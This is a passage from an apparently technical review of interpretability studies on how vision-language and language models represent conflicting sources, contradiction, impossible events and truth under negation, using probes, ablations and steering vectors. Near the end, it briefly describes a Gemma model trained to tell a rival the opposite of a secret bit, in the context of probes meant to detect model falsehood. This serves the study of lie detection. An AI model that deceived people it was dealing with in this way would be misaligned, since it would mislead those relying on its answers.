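*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) comes closest to showing that a model uses its internal representation of a mismatch. Hu gave models a version of the Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in coloured ink and the task is to name the ink colour. Each image contained two words. In InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 whose activity depended on whether the first word conflicted with its ink. Setting these features to zero raised the error rate on a conflicting second word from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word had matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it had not. The error rate on matching words hardly changed.

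The ablation may have removed a conflict signal, but a simpler explanation is that it weakened the model's ability to name ink colours. When the word "red" appears in red ink, the model can answer correctly by reading the word, so weaker colour naming would raise errors only on conflicting words. Hu also found that the features were active in many contexts and had no clear interpretation, and that the model sometimes answered "ink" after the ablation. Testing coloured shapes without words would show whether the ablation damages colour naming in general.

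Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions with a false premise, such as questions about an object that is not in the picture. In five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they replaced the output of each attention head with its output on a neutral question about the same image. Some heads made the model more likely to accept the premise, and others made it less likely. Removing the first group reduced hallucinations, removing the second increased them, and removing random heads made little difference.

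A linear probe on 40 of the resisting heads detected false premises about objects with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Without further training, it reached 0.77 to 0.89 on false premises about attributes. Jiang and colleagues then switched off the heads that push towards the premise, but only when the probe detected a conflict. In LLaVA-NeXT, this reduced hallucinations from 44.4% to 26.2%, while accuracy on neutral questions fell from 71.9% to 70.0%. In Qwen3-VL 8B, hallucinations fell only from 30.5% to 26.4%.

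The trigger is useful evidence that a conflict probe can improve answers. However, the researchers themselves connected the probe to the heads, so its success does not show that the model makes this connection on its own. The probe may also rely on wording, because the conflicting questions contain a premise that the neutral ones lack. Questions with a true premise would be a better comparison.

A model may not need a conflict signal to settle a conflict at all. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven open models on images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They fitted the equation

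log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the expectation) + c

Both weights had the expected sign in nearly all the models, and most fits needed no interaction term between them. The decision therefore behaves like a sum of the support for each answer, and a model could use such a sum to choose the eagle or the parrot without representing that the two conflict. The equation explains only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so it describes no more than a tendency.

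Their internal measurements support the same conclusion. The evidence from the image reached the final position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, at nearly the same depth whether or not the image agreed with the expectation. Removing the 20 attention heads most involved also had a similar effect in both cases. This similarity makes it less likely that such heads are recruited specifically under conflict, as *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) had described, at least when the conflict is between an image and stored knowledge.

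Those heads do help a model answer from the image, but multiplying their contributions by 3 corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had answered from expectation.

### Conflicts that arise during reasoning

Models that reason in writing can run into a conflict well before they answer. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts token by token in three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. They built each input to contain exactly one of three conflicts: between image and text, between image and stored knowledge, or between text and stored knowledge. The models produced more than 7,500 pieces of reasoning, and another language model marked the passages in which a conflict was active. Such passages appeared in 78% to 90% of the pieces, depending on the model, but made up only about 4% to 7%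 of the tokens.

The researchers then trained a probe to classify each token's hidden state as showing no conflict or one of the three kinds of conflict. It worked best in layers 15 to 22 of the 7-billion-parameter models and around layer 39 of the larger one. When they took the highest estimate within each passage, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, about as high as probes with hidden layers.

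The results for single tokens are much weaker. The probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and raised a false alarm on 11.3% of the others. If 500 of 10,000 tokens involved a conflict, the probe would flag about 267 of them along with about 1,070 ordinary tokens, so four out of five alarms would be false. Passage scores avoid much of this noise, but they require someone to mark where each passage begins and ends, and those boundaries would not be available when monitoring live reasoning.

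The probe may also pick up the topic or wording of the reasoning. Each input had only one kind of conflict, so a probe could tell the kinds apart from the type of question alone. The labels also came from what the model had written, where a phrase such as "but the image shows" would reveal the conflict. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the written reasoning would show how much the hidden states add.

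Tang and colleagues tried three interventions. One changes the word scores to give the image more influence, and another adds a steering vector. In the third, the probe guides the choice of each next token w among the most likely candidates:

new probability of w ∝ p(w) × exp(α × P(no conflict after w))

If two candidates are equally likely, α is 2, and the probe's estimate of "no conflict" is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second, probe guidance makes the first e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, times as likely as the second. When image and text conflicted, probe guidance cut the rate of conflict in R1-Onevision's reasoning from 0.10 to 0.02. That measure favours a method designed to avoid conflict states, so an independent check of the claims in the reasoning matters more. In that check, probe guidance reduced obvious errors by about 30%.

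Pushing a model towards the reliable source worked much better than pushing it towards the unreliable one, which mostly had little effect or made the output worse. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in ranking of sources, easy to reinforce and hard to reverse. But the reliable source was fixed for each kind of conflict, so the experiment cannot show how a model would rank two equally trustworthy sources.

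### Larger models and stated doubt

Larger models are better at reporting the source that a question asks about. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, extended their earlier behavioural experiment to eleven models of up to 32 billion parameters, using full captions instead of single labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B were almost perfect. When the researchers removed the markers that label the image and the caption in the prompt, the best models still reported the image well but reported the caption with close to chance accuracy. The study did not repeat the earlier consistency probe, which tested whether the image and caption agree. Its new probes tested whether a token came from the image or the text.

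The hidden states of the strongest models are not public, so only behavioural evidence is available for them. Vankadaru and DuTell found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also rely on an image more when it is clearer, but this behaviour does not show whether the models represent a mismatch internally.

A model may also detect a mismatch without reporting it. In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) changed one object or attribute in the captions of photographs and asked models about the changed detail. One of the four answer options was "Conflicting information – cannot answer". GPT-5 chose it in 86.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.5%, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose it in 7.8%, LLaVA-OneVision 7B in 0.16% and LLaVA-1.5 7B in 0.13%. A probe had detected mismatches almost perfectly in models from the same families as the last three, though with simpler captions. Every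 test case contained a conflict, so a high score could partly reflect a general tendency to choose that answer.

Training on such cases raised LLaVA-1.5's score from about 0% to 77%, so its design did not rule out a higher score. Newer small models do better without special training. According to *CAER* (2026), Qwen3-VL 8B corrected a false textual assumption in 63.4% of cases and Qwen3.5 9B in 62.4%. InternVL3 8B did so in 22.4%.

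None of these studies tests whether a model's stated doubt follows its internal conflict signal. Researchers would need to record the probe's estimate and the model's report for the same image-caption pairs, then change the signal and see whether the reports change with it. Work on confidence gives some reason to expect the two to differ. In an example from *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a model's word probabilities favoured the correct option with 80% confidence, but the model stated 65% confidence in a wrong one.

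Another way to detect a mismatch is to run the model separately on each source and compare the answers. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) compares the scores of the most likely words when the model is given only the image and when it is given only the text, and steers the model more strongly when they differ. In *Words Speak Louder?* (2026), a study of sentiment in video clips, such disagreement separated conflicting from consistent clips with an AUROC of up to 0.92, while differences between hidden states were a weak signal. Because the comparison is made outside the model, this method works even if no hidden state represents the mismatch, but it can only find disagreements that affect the answer to the question being asked.

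## Contradiction within a text

Researchers can run a model separately on an image and its caption and compare the answers, but they cannot always split a self-contradictory text this way. The words "square" and "circle" contradict each other only when they describe the same shape, as in "a square circle".

### Five kinds of conflict

Each row of the table pairs two nearly identical texts, one with a conflict and one without. The fourth row applies to a model that learned an older version of a program, in which the function exists.

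| Kind | With the conflict | Without it | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit contradiction | The door is open and the door is not open. | The door is open and the window is not open. | Two clauses |
| Definitional impossibility | She drew a square circle. | She drew a small circle. | The meanings of two words |
| Paradox | This sentence is false. | The previous sentence is false. | The sentence and its own consequences |
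| Conflict with stored knowledge | The new version removes this function. | The new version keeps this function. | The text and what the model learned |
| Plain falsehood | Lyon is the capital of France. | Lyon is a city in France. | The text and the facts |

The last two kinds often coincide, because most false texts conflict with the knowledge of a model that has learned the facts. But if the model is out of date or wrong, a true text can also conflict with what it learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two further kinds of conflict, between separate passages in a prompt and within a model's stored knowledge. A model has the second kind if its answer to a question changes with the wording.

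### Predicting a contradiction from half of it

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For one widely used dataset, crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the right label about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Poliak and colleagues found that year that labels in several other datasets could also be predicted better than by guessing without the first sentence.

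The workers often wrote contradictions by using words such as "nobody" and "no", or by describing someone as sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. The classifier learned to recognize these habits. It was not given the first sentence, so it could not have detected a contradiction.

A probe trained on such data could succeed in the same way. Researchers can prevent this by using every sentence equally often in contradictory and coherent pairs. For example, "The door is not open" contradicts "The door is open" but not "The window is open", so "not" appears in both kinds of pair and no longer predicts the label.

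### Puzzles and contradictions in Gemma 3

Lee asked Gemma 3 4B to label the 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The last label is for real puzzles that entail no contradiction, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Gemma gave the expected label in 55.3% of cases. Most of its errors came from overusing "paradox":

| Expected label | Statements | Gemma answered "paradox" |
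|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |

With the three labels other than "coherent" combined, Gemma flagged 92.6% of the problematic statements but accepted only 41.2% of the coherent ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.67. The linear probe's balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 before the first layer to a peak of 0.79 at layer 18 of 34, and was still 0.76 in the last layer. But with only 17 coherent statements, each one shifts balanced accuracy by about 3 points, so the probe's lead over Gemma's own answers amounts to about four statements.

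The controls, which supplied all the coherent statements, differ from the other statements in style. In one family, the control is "A square is drawn inside a circle", while another statement describes a figure that is a perfect square and a perfect circle "in the same geometric respect". A probe could separate everyday descriptions from philosophical puzzles without detecting incoherence. The surface baselines scored 0.54 or less, but this does little to rule that out, because they had to learn which words sound philosophical from fewer than 85 statements, whereas Gemma's hidden states already carry information about style from its training.

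A second probe predicted Gemma's own verdict, coherent or not, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92, but Gemma called only 12 statements coherent. Both probes used the hidden state just before the answer, so they may have detected a verdict that was already forming. Lee also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active only on paradoxes, but on only three of them (9%). Lee did not intervene on any of these signals and does not claim that the model has a single concept of impossibility.

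### Impossible and inconceivable events

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) drew finer distinctions in larger sets of sentences. Chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, and using fire is impossible, while "chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable because "yesterday" is the wrong kind of thing to use. For every two categories, they paired sentences, one from each category, and averaged the differences between their hidden states at the final full stop. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that average direction. They computed the directions from the sentences of *Shades of Zero* (2025) and tested them on three other datasets.

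In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified pairs at least as well as the models' sentence probabilities did. They reliably separated "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which uses the same words in a different order. They also worked when the inconceivable sentence contained the more closely related word. For example, the models tended to assign a higher probability to research "funded by the microscope", which is inconceivable, than to research "funded by the traveler", which is only improbable. The directions therefore reflect more than which words occur together.

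These sentences break physical laws or rules about what kind of thing can do what. None contains both a claim and its denial, so the results are more relevant to definitional impossibility than to explicit contradiction. Choosing the odder of two sentences is also easier than judging one sentence alone.

In a preliminary steering test, Lepori and colleagues added the directions while two small models completed 30 sentences. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon". The direction for impossible events changed this to "song", and the one for inconceivable events changed it to "smile". As expected, the endings became less probable as the direction went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But the test compared steered text with unsteered text, not with text steered by random vectors, which can also make a model's output less probable. The test also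 covered only writing, and a direction that helps a model write impossible sentences may not help it recognise them.

### Passages that disagree

Models that search for documents often receive passages that contradict each other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,781 such cases of six types, including misinformation, outdated claims and faulty chains of reasoning. In the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes distinguished conflicting from consistent inputs with an AUROC above 0.85 for most types.

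The model's answers were much worse. Llama answered correctly in 24.8% of cases that required finding a flaw in the reasoning, 27.5% of those with misinformation and 19.5% of those with outdated claims. The strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached only 44.3% on flawed reasoning. These results do not show that Llama ignored conflicts it had detected, because a model can detect that two passages disagree without knowing which one is right.

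The probes' success also varied in ways that suggest shortcuts. Conflicts over time, and between different people or things with the same name, became decodable at earlier layers than other conflicts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to explicit markers in the text, which a surface classifier might also detect. Conflicts that required reasoning or knowledge of the world became decodable at later layers, where the model would be more likely to compare meanings.

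Yang and colleagues also improved the answers by steering with a vector other than the conflict signal. They had found that a model's hidden state for several passages together was shifted from the average of its states for each passage alone towards its state for the first passage. The vector pushes the combined state back towards the average. Adding it at every generated token raised Llama's accuracy on outdated claims from 19.5% to 38.7%. This is causal evidence about a preference for early passages, which a model could have even when the passages do not conflict.

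### When a text contradicts what the model learned

Two studies looked for a signal of conflict between a passage and the model's stored knowledge. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found none in the early layers. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) reported that linear probes could detect the conflict in the middle layers but became less accurate in later ones.

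The way researchers create a conflict can introduce cues that a probe detects instead of the contradiction. Many datasets replace one name in a passage and leave the rest unchanged. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) notes that this makes the passage implausible in itself. Fluent counter-evidence lacks that cue, and in the paper it led models to follow the passage in 96% of cases. A probe may therefore be detecting a name that fits badly. If every conflicting passage is also false, the probe may instead be detecting falsehood along a truth direction. Testing it on true passages that contradict a model's outdated knowledge would distinguish falsehood from contradiction.

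Researchers can steer a model towards either its stored knowledge or the text it is given. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared the hidden states for a bare question, such as "What is the capital of France?", with those for the same question after a sentence giving Lyon as the answer. Adding the average difference at one layer moved four models towards their stored answer, and subtracting it moved them towards the passage. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) applied a similar method to code generation, but how well it worked depended on the task and on which source it steered towards.

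The vector from Lou and colleagues mixes the effect of a conflict with the effect of having any passage, because the first prompt has no passage. They therefore also computed vectors from passages that supported the stored answer or were unrelated to it. The table shows how many percentage points each vector added to the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B gave its stored answer, across four datasets of conflicting passages.

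| Dataset | Vector from conflicting passages | From supporting passages | From irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| CounterFact | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |
| MemoTrap | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |

Irrelevant passages gave 48% to 82% of the full effect, and the vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.88 to 0.90. Much of the effect evidently comes from a general tendency to rely on a passage, which requires no conflict signal, though Lou and colleagues emphasise the conflict vector's remaining advantage.

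### Stated authority and the choice of source

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports the most careful causal test of why a model follows a passage. Shih, Winnicki and Cao gave models the same false claim with different degrees of authority. Qwen2.5 7B followed "The grass is definitely purple" in about 90% of cases, but "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple" in only 14%.

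They estimated an authority direction s, scaled to length 1, from prompts whose claims agreed with the model's knowledge, so the direction could not encode a conflict. Then they swapped the values along it between matching prompts with false claims. For a rumour, the new hidden state is

h + (z_definite − z_rumour)s

where each z is the value of s·h in the unedited run. This uses values that occur naturally in the model, whereas ordinary steering may push hidden states to values they never take.

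Across eight layers, the effects of the two swaps added up to 68% of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. A complete exchange would total 200%. The average swap in Qwen shifted answers by about a third of the gap. Random directions had almost no effect.

In a second experiment, on facts about countries and US states, a direction found using one topic distinguished high from low authority on the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along that direction at a single layer changed the choice of source by at most 4 percentage points. A direction can therefore distinguish authority almost perfectly and have almost no causal effect, although changing several layers together might have had a larger effect.

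Attention heads are also unstable targets. *Memory vs. Context?* describes an earlier finding that heads which favour the passage can switch to favouring stored knowledge when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

### What a causal test of contradiction would need

There is little causal evidence about contradiction itself. In the closest experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026, *Slot Machines*) gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. They had found that the hidden states at Bob's words also contain Alice's trait, in a direction separate from the one for Bob's own. At the word "cool", they subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". The model then shifted towards reporting a conflict, although the text contained none. The effect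 appeared when they changed the input to the feed-forward layers, but not when they changed what attention heads read from those positions.

Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that feed-forward layers combine the two traits to compute a conflict. However, their experiment changed one of the traits and let the model compute the result, so it did not isolate a signal for the conflict itself. The conflict is also not a contradiction, since Alice can be uncool while Bob is cool.

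A direct test could start from pairs of sentences like these:

| | Anna was born first. | Ben was born first. |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is older than Ben. | Coherent | Contradiction |
| Anna is younger than Ben. | Contradiction | Coherent |

None of the sentences contains "not", and each appears in one coherent pair and one contradictory pair. As with images and captions, a linear probe cannot classify all four pairs correctly if the hidden state is only the sum of one contribution from each sentence. Researchers would use many such sets to find a contradiction direction, then test it on new subjects, such as distances or prices.

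Removing the direction while the model processes contradictory texts should stop it from reporting a contradiction, but it should still answer correctly what each sentence says. Adding the direction on coherent texts should make the model report a contradiction, and random directions of the same size should have neither effect. Researchers would need to ask both "Do these sentences contradict each other?" and "Can both sentences be true?", because a vector that only favours "yes" would push the model towards "yes" on both questions, and those answers are incompatible. If the direction is specific to contradiction, the model should still be able to reject a false sentence such as "Lyon is the capital of France" after the direction is removed.

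## Whether truth probes survive negation

To recognise that a sentence such as "Lyon is the capital of France" is false, a model has to check it against what it learned in training. Researchers have looked for the result of that check in a truth direction, a direction in hidden-state space that separates true statements from false ones. Negation is a sharp test of such a direction because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth while changing almost none of its words.

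| Statement | True? | Do the city and the country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

The columns match for the two affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on such statements could learn to detect either truth or familiar pairs of words. The columns are opposite for the negated statements, so a probe that detects familiar pairs will get every one of them wrong. To track truth, a probe has to reverse its output when "not" appears.

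These statements form the same two-by-two arrangement as two photographs paired with two captions. So if a linear probe separates true from false statements about new cities, that is good evidence that the model has combined the fact with the negation.

### Truth directions and their first failure

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that linear probes on language models' hidden states could separate true from false statements, and that the directions the probes found carried over to new topics and sentence structures. They also found that changing the hidden states along such a direction strongly affected the models' judgments of truth.

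An earlier method needed no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. In practice, the two are usually a yes-or-no question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". If the probe gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

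(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to one, and the second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, Burns and colleagues found that this method was 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It remained accurate when a prompt led the models to answer incorrectly.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features other than truth satisfy the same condition. Suppose a probe assigns p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse to every other question. Both terms are zero, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods sometimes picked up a prominent feature other than knowledge. The condition also can't distinguish a truth probe from one that labels every true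 statement false, because reversing all the probabilities leaves both terms unchanged.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes on negated sentences. They used LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe design, a small network with three hidden layers. They trained the probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, then tested them on scientific facts and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second round, they added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

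| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

About half of the negated facts are true, so the first-round probes did worse than guessing. Results were similar for negated statements about companies, where the probes scored 43% to 56% in the first round and 57% to 63% in the second. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that is only correlated with truth in the training data.

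But the probes detected more than familiar pairs. If "not" had never changed their outputs, their accuracy on negated facts should have been near 18%, the share of affirmative facts they got wrong. They scored about twice that, so the negation must have changed the hidden states in some way.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise and an average that doesn't depend on truth, the hidden state is

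h = t·g + t·s·p

Here g is a general truth direction, which has the same sign for affirmative and negated statements, and p is a direction whose sign flips between them. True and false statements therefore separate along g + p if they are affirmative and along g − p if they are negated.

Suppose g and p are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 1.2, so that g = (1, 0) and p = (0, 1.2). A simple probe has weights equal to half the difference between the average true state and the average false state. Its weights are (1, 1.2) if it is trained on affirmative statements, but (1, 0) if it is trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, because the contributions of p then cancel.

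| Statement | Hidden state | Score after affirmative training | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1.2) | 2.44 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1.2) | −2.44 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1.2) | −0.44 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1.2) | 0.44 | −1 |

With a threshold of zero, the first probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. The second probe classifies all four correctly. In general, the first probe gives a true negated statement the score |g|² − |p|², so it misclassifies negated statements whenever p is longer than g.

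The second coordinate in the table shows whether the city and the country belong together. It is 1.2 for both statements about France and −1.2 for both about Japan. *How well do truth probes generalise* calls this kind of feature "close association" and uses Beijing and China as the example. On such statements, the polarity-dependent direction may just detect familiar pairs. Only the general direction requires the model to take "not" into account.

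The training set doesn't need equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. If a share q of the statements is negated, the weights become g + (1 − 2q)p, and with these lengths the probe classifies negated statements correctly once q exceeds about 15%. This may help explain the second round of Levinstein and Herrmann's test, in which the 550 negated statements were only about 3% of more than 16,000 training examples. The calculation is for a simpler probe than theirs, but it suggests that they added too few negated statements to show whether adding more would have worked.

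Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Gemma 7B, LLaMA 2 13B and LLaMA 3 8B. A classifier that uses both distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In an online discussion, Bürger said the experiments could not rule out that the general direction was a mixture of several features rather than one basic feature. If it is a mixture, some of its components might change sign on unfamiliar inputs, as p does when a sentence contains "not".

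### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that truth probes fail on negated statements because of the model being probed. For each of six topics and eight Llama models, they trained a probe on affirmative statements and tested it on the negated versions. They counted a topic as passed if the probe's AUROC on the negated statements exceeded 0.5.

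| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

More capable models passed on more topics. Bao and colleagues used three kinds of linear probe and one with hidden layers, and the choice of probe made almost no difference for the chat version of Llama 2 13B and more capable models. On a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.58 even on affirmative statements, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes alone could not have produced the truth direction.

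An AUROC just above 0.5 requires only that true negated statements tend to score slightly higher than false ones, which is far too weak for a usable truth detector. The test set also contains only negated statements, so the result doesn't show whether one threshold works for both affirmative and negated statements.

The comparison between probes leaves out another possible cause, the training data. All four probes learned from affirmative statements, where truth and familiar pairs coincide, so the examples did not determine which of the two a probe should detect, whatever its type. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With an ally, the secret bit and the required answer are always the same. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to play the game, a probe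 trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, although it had about twice as many training examples.

A very low AUROC is therefore informative. In conversations with rivals, a probe's AUROCs for the true bit and for the required answer add up to 1 because the two labels are opposite. The same holds for truth and familiar pairs in negated statements. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for familiar pairs, and the low score for truth does not show that the model lacks a representation of truth.

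*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on some kinds of falsehood failed on others, but a single probe trained on all of them worked on all of them. How well a probe transferred depended almost entirely on the angle between its direction and that of a probe trained on the new data, measured with more weight on directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. In the two-direction account, the two probes' directions are g + p and g − p.

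### The answer changes from layer to layer

Bao and colleagues tested each model at one layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same kind of probe had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then generalised well in the middle layers.

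The lengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a transition within the computation rather than a universal property of the model. This fits the calculation above, in which the verdicts reverse if p is longer than g and recover once g is longer.

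An AUROC near 0 on the negated test set suggests that early-layer probes detect whether a city and country belong together. Poulis and colleagues say these probes mainly capture a sentence's polarity, but every statement in the set contains "not", so a polarity probe would give them all about the same score and have an AUROC near 0.5. The model seems to retrieve the association in its early layers and combine it with "not" later.

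Layer 12 is also where Bao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions are about equally strong there, so one would expect a mixed result like the model's four topics out of six, and it might have passed more a few layers later. For Llama 2 7B, most topics had no clear best layer. Some of the apparent differences between models could therefore reflect how far the computation had progressed at the chosen layer.

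Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement and the cue "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the statement alone. At certain layers, probes trained on statements without the prompt did much worse on statements with it, both affirmative and negated.

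### Training a model can reverse the probe

Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence that the model matters. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used negated statements about cities and countries to test six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. The study uses a value called d′ to measure how well answers or probe scores separate true from false statements. Chance is 0, negative values mean that false statements rank above true ones, and the maximum here is 4.54.

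| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Linear probes reached the maximum in every base model and at least 4.31 in every post-trained one. Laubrock infers that all the models had combined the fact with the negation, even where their answers did not reflect this. But the probes appear to have been trained only on negated statements. Such a statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together, so a probe could score 4.54 by detecting familiar pairs and classifying those statements as false.

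A second probe, trained on affirmative statements, is a stricter test. On negated statements, it had a d′ of −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, d′ rose to 0.69 and 3.05, respectively. The type of probe and its training statements were the same before and after, so the change must come from the model. In the two-direction account, fine-tuning would have made the general direction stronger than the polarity-dependent one at the depth tested, two thirds of the way through the network.

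This supports part of Bao and colleagues' claim. Whether a probe trained on affirmative statements works on negated ones depends on the model, and sometimes on its fine-tuning more than its size. But if a probe swaps true and false on negated statements, that alone can't show that the model has no general truth direction, because the probe's training may not have required finding it.

Laubrock also copied hidden states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying the layer 12 states at the statement transferred 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus, copying the states at the statement never transferred more than 23%, but copying the layer 10 states at the positions after it transferred 96%. Fine-tuning evidently changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, whereas in Apertus it mainly changed how the model prepares its answer.

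### "And", "or", counting and double negation

Probes do well on statements joined by "and". Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single facts in Llama 3.1 8B generalised well to sentences that join two facts, such as one that places Paris in France and Dortmund in Germany. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes scored above 0.5 on all six topics, and they did better on "and" than on "or" for three of them.

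Sentences joined by "and" or "or" are easier tests than negation. Suppose a probe only counts how many of the two cities in a sentence are paired with the right country. With "and", true sentences score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1. With "or", true sentences score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0. Within each type, every true sentence scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1.0 even if the model ignores the connecting word. A stricter test would mix both types and use a single threshold, since a sentence with one right and one wrong pair is false with "and" but true with "or".

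Counting is harder to solve by adding up pairs. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Whether such a statement is true depends on how the stated number compares with the actual one. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on them. The two-city probe already did worse on lists of three. A truth direction that works for simple facts, even when they contain "not", doesn't necessarily work for statements whose truth the model has to work out in several steps.

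The datasets in these probe studies contain no sentences with more than one negation. "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" is true, but a model that reverses its answer whenever a sentence contains "not" would label it false. A probe that only detects familiar pairs, such as Paris and France, would label it correctly without tracking negation. Researchers would therefore have to test single and double negations of the same facts together, and a general truth direction should classify both correctly.

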